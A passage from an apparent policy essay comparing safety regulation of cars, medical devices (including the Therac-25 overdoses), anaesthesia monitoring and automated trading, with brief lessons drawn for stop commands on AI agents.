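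The evidence that Toyota's safety mechanisms had serious gaps is stronger than the evidence that those gaps caused this crash. In some courts a plaintiff may not need to prove that link fully. Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, a federal ruling on a crash in Georgia, noted that no single expert had tied an identified defect to the collision. Selna dismissed the claims of negligence and faulty manufacture but let the design-defect claim go to trial, because the law did not require the plaintiff to name a specific defect. The same court had earlier struck out a late report by Barr on a supposed "full throttle bug" (US District Court for the Central District of California's *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013)).

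Toyota paid far more outside these trials. In December 2012 it agreed, without admitting fault, to a $1.6 billion settlement with owners over economic losses. Some recent models also received software that lets the brake override the accelerator. In March 2014 Toyota paid a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public. Koopman stresses that the penalty concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals, so it does not support the software theory.

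Regulators responded more cautiously. NASA had recommended that NHTSA consider the controls that railways, aerospace, the military and medicine use for safety-critical functions. In 2011, the US Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering rules on brake override and data recorders, and research into the reliability of electronics. Three years later, Koopman wrote that federal standards still did not cover the usual questions of software safety.

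### UN vehicle approval

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, unlike in the United States, a new car model needs official approval before it goes on sale. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations. When Helmig wrote, there were about 126 of these regulations, mostly about individual components.

Some regulations now deal with functional safety directly. UN Regulation 79, on steering, requires a manufacturer that uses complex electronic controls to explain its safety concept to the approval authority, including what the system does after a fault. Testers can then simulate faults to check the explanation. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h.

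Under Regulation 157, the authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and the auditors must be competent in ISO 26262. The regulation does not require compliance with the standard, but a manufacturer that used another method would have to justify it to auditors trained in ISO 26262. A newer rule, UN Regulation 171, has covered advanced driver assistance since September 2024. The UN forum responsible for these rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. That regulation would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

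### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO states that the standard does not address how well a system performs when it is working as designed. If an emergency braking camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in the dark and the pedestrian dies, this is not a malfunction under the standard as long as every component was working and the software did what its designers specified.

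ISO wrote another standard, ISO 21448, to cover this gap, and published the full version in 2022. Developers who follow it look for conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, such as glare or an unusual road layout, and for ways drivers might foreseeably misuse the system. They then improve the design or restrict where the system can operate, and test for dangerous conditions they had not thought of.

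Machine learning also makes safety requirements harder to check. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and review that code. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so there may be no particular lines to review. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, therefore covers the data, training and testing of AI in road vehicles. Since 2020, an American standard, UL 4600, has set out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain.

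AI agents are likely to need both kinds of protection. An agent might delete the wrong files even though every component is working, and a standard about malfunctions would not cover that. A stop command that runs inside the same program as the agent could fail along with it, as Toyota's fail-safes, according to Barr, would have failed with Task X.

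## Medical device software: a regulator that must say yes before sale

American carmakers certify their own models, but the maker of a risky medical device needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA has had this power since 1976, yet it allowed the sale of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose maker had replaced many hardware safety mechanisms with software. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The FDA has since used its power over sales to give private standards on software and quality much more force.

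### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 law

Congress extended federal drug law to medical devices in 1938, when most devices were fairly simple. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon called for a separate device law. In September 1970, a committee led by Ted Cooper, the head of a federal research institute, recommended sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation each needed.

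Congress acted after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, was linked to thousands of reported injuries. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, dates the hearings on the device to 1975. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. The injuries made a law urgent, but its three device classes came from a plan drawn up nearly six years earlier.

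| Class | Devices covered | Original requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | General rules, such as those on manufacturing, are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective | Notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing |
| II | General rules are not enough, but experts know enough to write a performance standard | Notify the FDA and meet the standard, once there is one |
| III | The device sustains life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and too little is known to write a standard | Full approval, based on evidence that the device is safe and effective |

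Full approval usually involves clinical studies. Most makers use the notification route instead, known as 510(k) after its section of the law. The maker identifies a similar device already on the market, called a predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device for sale under the same rules as the predicate. If not, the device goes into Class III unless the maker gets it reclassified.

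Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market. The FDA sorted them into classes by type, without checking whether each product was safe. The Class III devices among them needed full approval only after the FDA called for applications for their type, and by April 2011 it had not done so for every type.

The FDA was short of staff, and refusing a claim of equivalence created more work, because someone then had to review or reclassify the device. The agency also let makers link a new device to a pre-1976 one through a chain of intermediate products. Between 1976 and 2009, it refused the claim in only 1 to 4 per cent of each year's notifications.

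### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a linear accelerator, a machine that fires a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. Leveson and Turner reconstructed its accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat shallow tissue with electrons, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe strength. To reach deeper tissue, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A metal "flattener" evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

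AECL's earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, mechanisms that stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. Its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks. The software both positioned the turntable and checked its position. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from two earlier machines.

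In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety but left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying that figure.

### The eight-second edit

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying a radiation dose that was far too low and the message "Malfunction 54", which its manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed a key to continue.

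The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

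The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen. The software loads the settings for an X-ray beam and starts adjusting the magnets that bend it, which takes about 8 seconds.
2. Within those 8 seconds, the operator goes back, changes the mode to electrons and returns to the bottom.
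3. The software is supposed to look for edits while it adjusts the magnets, but a mistake in the code makes it stop looking after the first step. It misses the change and keeps the X-ray settings.
4. Another part of the software, running at the same time, does read the change and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. No check compares the beam settings with the turntable. The screen shows the corrected prescription, and the operator can turn on the beam.

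Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. The overdose overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, so the screen showed a low dose.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students' unusual edits triggered the error, but a separate hardware circuit kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The same error killed two patients in Tyler, where the machine lacked such interlocks. This unusually close comparison is strong evidence that the missing interlocks mattered more than the bug.

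A different bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through a setup routine, but it could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass reset it to zero. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter reset, so the software skipped the check and fired the beam with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April.

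### How AECL and the regulators responded

The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch system and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima hospital reported a suspicious burn in early 1986, a year before its second accident, AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it. The hospital's staff accepted this partly because of the claimed improvement.

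Canada's radiation regulator had already come close to the right remedy in November 1985, when it asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable's position and for changes to the software. AECL had not fitted the device when the Tyler accidents happened four months later.

The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not. AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. On 2 May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and complained that the letter did not describe the danger. It ordered AECL to notify its customers again and submit a plan to correct the machine.

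The FDA asked for a software test plan, and AECL answered that no single plan existed. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and this advice stood until August 1987. AECL revised its plan five times before the FDA was satisfied. The main corrections were:

- A hardware circuit to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.
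- Interlocks to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position, and a separate sensor to show operators where it was.
- A full restart after any dose fault, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing one key.
- Clear error messages, and fixes for the bugs found in Tyler and Yakima.

Hospitals also pushed for these changes. Their physicists formed a user group, which agreed on a list of modifications with AECL and the regulators at its March 1987 meeting. Some hospitals had already added their own interlocks, and AECL had called the one in Vancouver redundant.

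Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software error. But he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another error appeared.

### Why FDA review had not stopped the machine

The FDA required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25, so AECL had to show that the machine was equivalent to one already on sale. The Therac-25 gave the same kinds of treatment as earlier accelerators, but it used software for protection that the earlier machines provided with hardware. A review based on similarity could easily miss the importance of that change.

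Full approval might not have caught the bugs either, because they appeared only when an operator acted at a particular moment. AECL and hospitals had run the machines for thousands of hours without an accident. But a reviewer who had to judge the machine's safety directly would have had more reason to ask why the safety analysis ignored software errors.

In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report serious incidents and gave the FDA more powers over devices already on sale. But it also endorsed the FDA's generous reading of "substantially equivalent" and let makers use almost any legally marketed device as a predicate, except one that had gone through full approval. The law excluded devices that the FDA or a court had ordered off the market, so a maker could apparently still cite one that another company had withdrawn voluntarily.

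Critics object that if the FDA never examined the first device properly, each later device cleared as equivalent to it may have the same faults. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court quoted with approval a critic who wrote that equivalence decisions "provide little protection to the public". The Institute of Medicine also found that clearance generally does not mean that the FDA has evaluated the safety of either the new device or the earlier one it was compared with.

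The process has some merit, because years of clinical use provide some evidence that a predicate is safe, and makers can improve their products without full approval each time. The FDA can also ask for clinical data if a new device uses different technology. But long use of the Therac-20 would not have revealed much about the Therac-25's software, because the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden the same error.

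### Declaring conformity to a standard

The 1976 law expected the FDA to write performance standards for Class II devices, but the agency made little progress. In 1997 Congress gave it the easier option of recognising consensus standards. A maker can then submit a signed declaration that its device conforms to a recognised standard, instead of arguing each point separately.

Under the U.S. Code's *Performance standards*, the FDA can reject the declaration only if the maker's data do not support it or the standard does not apply to the device. The maker must keep the data for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and the FDA can ask to see them at any time.

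The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains that a maker may prove its case without following a recognised standard, and that conformity usually covers only part of what an application must show. A maker that declares conformity must follow the standard without deviation, and falsifying a declaration is illegal. Makers still have a strong reason to follow recognised standards, because a declaration reduces paperwork and can shorten the FDA's review.

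The system depends on honest and competent testing. The FDA has found that some makers use the wrong version of a standard or one that does not fit their device. According to the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, the agency now runs a voluntary programme to accredit testing laboratories, meant to increase its confidence in test results.

### IEC 62304 and software safety classes

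The main standard for medical software is IEC 62304, first published in 2006, which the FDA recognises. It sets out how a maker should develop and maintain software, which it divides into three classes by the harm a failure could do. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. The higher the class, the more the maker must do to document and test the software, as with the higher levels of ISO 26262. The Therac-25's treatment software would have been in class C.

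The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, made the classes depend more on risk, so a maker can now count protection outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, when choosing a class. The amendment also added requirements for legacy software, meaning products still on sale whose makers cannot show that they followed the current standard. These requirements matter for old code like the Therac-6 routines that AECL reused.

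IEC 62304 does not cover the final validation of the whole device, which other standards address. A maker could follow the standard carefully and still leave out a hardware backup that the device needs. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so software that worked safely in one machine may be dangerous in another. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

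### ISO 13485 becomes part of a federal rule

Makers can choose whether to use IEC 62304, but they must follow the FDA's rule on quality management. That rule first took effect in December 1978. The rule did not include controls on design until a revision took effect in June 1997, long after AECL had designed the Therac-25.

The current version of the FDA's quality rules for device makers, the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, has been in force since 2 February 2026. It incorporates by reference ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for how device makers manage quality, including risk. If the standard conflicts with federal law, federal law prevails.

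The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. The main purpose of the change was to align American rules with those of other countries. But FDA inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let companies withhold.

The FDA has kept control over which text is binding and how it is enforced. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that a new edition of ISO 13485 will not become binding unless the agency amends its rule. A certificate from a private auditor does not exempt a company from FDA inspection. ISO 13485 is free to read online, unlike many standards that have become law.

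### Cybersecurity: from advice to grounds for refusal

In 2014 the FDA published guidance on cybersecurity for new devices, and in 2016 it published guidance for devices already on sale. Makers did not have to follow these recommendations.

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the main federal law on drugs and devices. The section applies to "cyber devices", broadly devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and provide updates. They must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

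The law took effect on 29 March 2023. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the FDA generally planned to help makers correct incomplete applications until 1 October and could refuse to accept them after that. Section 524B covers 510(k) clearance as well as full approval, so a maker cannot avoid the requirements by pointing to an older device with equally poor security.

The FDA keeps updating its guidance, most recently in February 2026. The guidance describes how makers can meet the law's requirements, and it can change faster than a statute. It also covers devices that need no application, but for those it is only advice.

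There is little evidence yet on whether section 524B has made devices harder to attack. MedDeviceGuide (2026), a trade publication, estimates that a letter from the FDA about cybersecurity gaps adds 8 to 12 weeks to a review. If that is right, makers have a commercial reason to address security before they apply. But the requirements cover new applications, so hospitals may keep using older, less secure devices for years.

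## Anaesthesia monitors: a malpractice insurer and a profession's own rules

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical monitor, but it does not make anaesthetists use one. In the United States, the requirement to use monitors came mainly from the profession and its malpractice insurers. The Harvard teaching hospitals adopted minimum rules for monitoring patients in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted national ones in 1986. The ASA added the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, to its standard in 1989, although no randomised trial had shown that it saved lives.

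### What the monitors detect

General anaesthesia weakens breathing, and many operations also need muscle-relaxing drugs that stop it. A machine then pushes oxygen into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. If the hose comes loose or the tube has gone into the oesophagus (the passage to the stomach), no oxygen reaches the lungs, and the unconscious patient cannot warn anyone. Lungs filled with ordinary air hold enough oxygen for only a minute or two. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand adds several minutes. Once the blood runs short of oxygen, the brain can soon suffer permanent damage.

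A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two kinds of light differently when it is carrying oxygen, so the device can calculate what share of it is carrying oxygen. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath. The lungs give off carbon dioxide with every breath and the stomach almost none, so a capnograph can reveal a misplaced breathing tube or a loose hose within a few breaths.

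The oximeter reacts more slowly because the oxygen in the blood has to fall first. Extra oxygen can also keep its reading normal when the patient is breathing weakly. At a conference described by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2011), one speaker said that for patients without a breathing tube, oximetry was best at detecting weak breathing in those not receiving extra oxygen, and capnography was best in those who were.

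Before these devices, anaesthetists relied on skin colour, chest movement and a stethoscope. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), a study of malpractice claims, examined 94 cases in which a breathing tube had gone into the oesophagus. In 48 per cent of the cases where the records showed that someone had listened for breath sounds, the sounds had wrongly suggested that the tube was in the windpipe.

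### Who moved first

The Harvard rules are the best known, but a Californian insurer had made similar demands ten years earlier. In the mid-1970s commercial insurers were leaving the malpractice market or raising premiums as much as fivefold, so doctors set up their own insurers. In 1975 one of these, The Doctors' Company, required anaesthetists, as a condition of their policies, to use two methods of basic monitoring at once, monitor children's temperature, and stay in the room unless someone equally competent took over (Sabella, 1987, *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*).

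Harvard's medical community owned its insurer, the Controlled Risk Insurance Company (CRICO), according to *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards* (Pandya, Majid and Desai). Anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty but accounted for 12 per cent of CRICO's payouts. CRICO took this problem to the heads of anaesthesia at Harvard's nine hospitals, who set up a committee under John Eichhorn. The committee studied every anaesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984, Eichhorn recalls in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology to Improved* (2024). Most of the catastrophes involved breathing problems that nobody had noticed.

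Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, dates the Harvard standards to 25 March 1985, with a revision on 3 July. Eichhorn gives 1 July, which may be when they took effect. Arizona's society of anaesthetists had issued guidelines a month before Harvard, on 23 February, but these were only recommendations. Harvard's standards were compulsory:

- An anaesthetist must be present throughout.
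- The anaesthetist must measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and keep the heart's electrical trace on display.
- During general anaesthesia, the anaesthetist must continuously monitor both breathing and circulation. Acceptable methods include watching the breathing bag and feeling a pulse.
- An alarm must detect a loose hose whenever a ventilator is in use.
- An analyser with an alarm must check that the gas contains enough oxygen.
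- A means of measuring temperature must be close by.

The standards listed oximetry and capnography as acceptable methods but required neither. The committee published the standards in the medical journal JAMA in August 1986. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes them as affordable and reports that the expected resistance never appeared, though Eichhorn later wrote that adoption took "some convincing".

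### From nine hospitals to a national standard

A 1982 television documentary about anaesthesia deaths had embarrassed the profession. Ellison Pierce, a Harvard anaesthetist who became president of the ASA in 1984, had the society set up a committee on standards. Eichhorn, its secretary, brought the unpublished Harvard rules as a model. The ASA adopted its own version on 21 October 1986.

The national standard only "encouraged" oximetry and capnography. *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) reports that the committee thought it impractical to require such expensive equipment. The committee also doubted whether the devices performed consistently and whether manufacturers could supply enough of them. The ASA made oximetry mandatory in 1989 and capnography some years later.

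The ASA chose the word "standards" instead of "guidelines" because of how courts would treat it. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) argues that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored the standards and injured a patient was certain to lose a malpractice suit. The ASA had now written down what a careful anaesthetist would do, whereas the judges in *The T.J. Hooper* had to work out for themselves what a careful tug owner would do.

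### The size of the discounts

Some insurers then began to charge less for compliance. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists discounts of between 6 and 25 per cent:

| State and insurer | Condition | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Joint Underwriting Association | ASA standards, plus both monitors where appropriate | 15 or 20 per cent from 1987, depending on the type of policy |
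| Texas, Medical Liability Trust | ASA standards | 6 per cent from 1987, later 25 per cent |
| Oregon, Northwest Physicians Mutual | Guidelines similar to those in Massachusetts | 15 per cent from 1989 |
| Kansas, Medical Mutual | ASA standards | 25 per cent |
| Alabama, Mutual Insurance | Both monitors, with a record of their use | 20 per cent from July 1990 |
| Indiana, Physicians Insurance Company | Both monitors | 20 per cent |
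| Louisiana, Medical Mutual | Pulse oximeter, compulsory from 1990 | 20 per cent |

The Massachusetts insurer also moved anaesthetists who complied into lower risk classes. Their premium fell from $24,268 in the old class to $17,219 by July 1990, or about $13,800 after the discount.

Harvard's premiums fell further, by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn argues that only a large drop in accidents could explain this. But part of a 33 per cent cut in 1989 was a reduction for every medical speciality, not just anaesthesia, according to *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (Holzer, 1989), a letter from an executive of the Harvard insurance programme.

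Anaesthetists' premiums in California had also fallen relative to the average doctor's before the ASA acted. Sabella's figures imply that anaesthetists paid 58 per cent more than the average doctor in 1976 and 17 per cent less in 1987. The conditions that The Doctors' Company imposed in 1975 may have helped, or anaesthesia may have been getting safer for other reasons.

### New Jersey's insurers say no

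Insurers did not take the lead everywhere. *New Jersey Enacts Anesthesia Standards* (Moss, 1989) recounts that the state's society of anaesthetists asked the two main insurers in 1985 to write standards into their policies. The insurers were reluctant and thought state law would not allow it, so the society turned to the health department. A series of accidents at one hospital then embarrassed state officials, who had no figures on anaesthesia deaths.

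The resulting regulation, published in February 1989, made both monitors mandatory and gave hospitals six months to install or order the required equipment. Only 5 of the first 31 hospitals surveyed would have met it. *The New Jersey Experience* (Moss, 1996) reports that hospitals replaced about 250 of the 500 anaesthesia machines then in use.

The state's hospital association had objected to the cost. Hospitals normally bought the equipment, but the premium discount went to the anaesthetist, so the discount alone gave hospitals little reason to buy monitors. A few hospitals told their anaesthetists to buy the monitors themselves.

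### Did accidents fall?

Eichhorn's 1989 study of 1,001,000 relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals found 11 major accidents during surgery that were due solely to anaesthesia. Ten happened among the 757,000 patients treated before the monitoring standards and one among the 244,000 treated afterwards. Eichhorn judged that the standards would have prevented most of the earlier accidents, including those responsible for 88 per cent of the malpractice payouts.

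The accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but there were only 11 accidents in total. If the standards had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in five chance that no more than one of them would fall in the later period. Islam and Auerbach also note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the difference was not statistically significant. A later review with more patients found a more than fivefold reduction. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the new monitors from the effect of closer attention, because hospitals were buying oximeters while anaesthetists were changing their habits. Eichhorn was also judging rules that his own committee had written in response to many of the same accidents.

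Claims data from the rest of Massachusetts suggested an even larger improvement, but they are inconsistent. Pierce reports in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (1989) that the Joint Underwriting Association had 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin, however, puts the same insurer's earlier average at only six to eight a year. Patients can take years to file a claim, so the most recent years may look safer than they were. Zeitlin objected in *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far* (1990) that nobody had yet made a valid before-and-after comparison, and that deaths had apparently fallen sharply between 1955 and 1983, before the standards existed.

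For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed closed (resolved) malpractice claims from 17 insurers and could reach a judgment on 1,097 of them. They thought additional monitors could have prevented 31.5 per cent of the injuries, and that an oximeter and a capnograph together might have prevented 93 per cent of those. The cases they judged preventable cost 11 times as much as the others.

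These files are good evidence of how people came to harm, but weaker evidence of how many patients monitors would have saved. The reviewers already knew that each patient had been injured, which makes a missed warning easier to spot. The files also leave out patients who had the same problem but recovered, and those who never sued.

### The Danish trial

The best test of the oximeter was a trial that Moller and colleagues published in 1993. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to have an oximeter or not, both during surgery and in the recovery room. Most of the results below come from *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a Cochrane systematic review by Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014).

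| Result | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10 per cent | 9.4 per cent |
| Died in hospital | 1.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |
| Signs of poor blood supply to the heart during surgery | 12 patients | 26 patients |

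Staff with an oximeter noticed far more episodes of low oxygen and gave more patients extra oxygen, but their patients did not have fewer complications overall. The difference in heart problems was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many outcomes, so it could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 per cent, so it probably did not miss a substantial reduction.

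But the trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent catastrophes. Whitcher, Ream and colleagues (1988), in *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring*, estimated from insurance data that preventable serious injuries led to about 1.5 paid claims per 10,000 anaesthetics. At that rate, the group without oximeters would have had one or two such injuries, and even preventing all of them would not have produced a detectable difference.

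A standard formula gives the approximate size of trial needed for a rare harm:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the monitor, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the monitor halved the rate from 1.5 to 0.75 per 10,000, each group would need about 314,000 patients, or 30 times as many as in Denmark. A trial of a stop command for AI agents would also need very large groups if the disasters the command was meant to prevent were rare.

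The Cochrane review by Pedersen and colleagues could not solve this problem by adding other studies, because about 90 per cent of the 22,992 patients in its five trials came from the Danish trial. They found no evidence that oximetry improved outcomes and called its value "questionable". That conclusion is fair for common complications, but less so for rare catastrophes. The reviewers also point out that the trials took place in hospitals with high standards of care, and that oximeters might make more difference elsewhere.

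### Why nobody waited for proof

The ASA required oximetry four years before the Danish results came out. By then many anaesthetists considered it unethical to withhold a monitor for an experiment. Their own experience also seemed convincing. In the Danish trial, 18 per cent of the anaesthetists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80 per cent felt more secure with one.

Gravenstein had predicted in March 1986 that the rules would spread even without scientific evidence for any particular set. Critics would ask an anaesthetist who ignored the rules whether following them could have done any harm, and after an injury that question would be hard to answer in court.

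Insurers also did not need to be certain that monitors would prevent claims. In 1988, anaesthetists in Massachusetts who complied paid a premium of $20,210. A 20 per cent discount on that premium would cost the insurer $4,042 a year. The median payment in the claims study of breathing problems was $200,000, so the discount pays for itself if the monitors prevent one such claim a year among about 50 anaesthetists. If each gives 1,000 anaesthetics a year, the rate from Whitcher and colleagues implies seven or eight paid claims a year among them, so the monitors would have to prevent only about one in seven.

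Harvard was an unusually easy place to start. CRICO insured the whole faculty, so its files covered every hospital and it could adopt a stricter policy without fear of losing anaesthetists to a competitor. Because the Harvard medical community owned CRICO, lower payouts also benefited the people who had to follow the rules. Heads of department could require their staff to comply, and the 1985 rules mostly called for inexpensive equipment and habits that many anaesthetists already had. The more expensive monitors became compulsory later, when they were already common. Anaesthetists also had a reason to act first. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) warn in *From the Literature*, a summary of the JAMA article, that outsiders might otherwise impose rules the profession disliked.

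The ASA has since become reluctant to write more of these standards because of the same legal force that made them effective. Eichhorn thinks it highly unlikely that the society will issue another detailed "standard of care". It now prefers "practice parameters", which its committees base on exhaustive reviews of the evidence. But some lawyers for injured patients treat these as binding standards too.

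## Automated trading: limits and kill switches on software that acts by itself

A trading program can send more than 1,000 orders to a stock exchange every second, so losses may already be large by the time a person notices a fault. Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required stockbrokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their waiting orders at once.

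### Trading under a broker's name

Only brokers can be members of American stock exchanges, so everyone else has to trade through one. Each order carries the identifying code of the broker, who is legally responsible for the order. Customers' orders normally passed through the broker's computers first, but some brokers let customers use the code to send orders straight to the exchange, which saved a fraction of a second. This was called "naked access" if the broker applied no checks of its own. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, cited an estimate in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* that naked access made up 38 per cent of daily trading in American shares.

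The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), its proposal for a rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would add up to:

1,000 × 120 seconds × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Smaller accidents had already happened. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In September 2008 erroneous orders from one firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93 per cent. A year later the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million, which occurred because another broker trading through it had far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange had sent alerts during the day, but Southwest failed to stop the trading.

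Brokers therefore had legal and financial reasons to check orders. Many skipped the checks anyway, probably because checking slowed orders down and customers preferred faster brokers.

### A rule already in preparation before the flash crash

The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule, officially Rule 15c3-5, before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The commissioners voted to propose the rule on 13 January, and public comments were due by 29 March. The proposal already contained the credit limits, the checks for erroneous orders, the broker's exclusive control and the yearly certificate from the chief executive. The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November.

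Regulators had been trying to deal with naked access for years. According to The TRADE's *End of the naked trader*, some reportedly believed that notices to exchange members in 2002 and 2004 had already banned it. Brokers read the notices differently, and the SEC described such guidance as mainly advisory. Nasdaq won approval for a stricter rule in January 2010, but it covered only trading on Nasdaq. The SEC wanted the same requirements everywhere, so that nobody could avoid them by switching exchanges.

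The crash may have made the SEC act faster, but the idea for the rule did not come from the crash. The SEC voted unanimously to adopt the rule (SEC, 2010). Its announcement also mentions pilot rules that pause trading in certain shares when the price moves by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Those pauses were a more direct response to the crash.

### One order's path through the checks

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5*, 2011) applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange, even when it trades for itself. The broker's systems must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate an earlier order. They must also block trades that a customer is not allowed to make.

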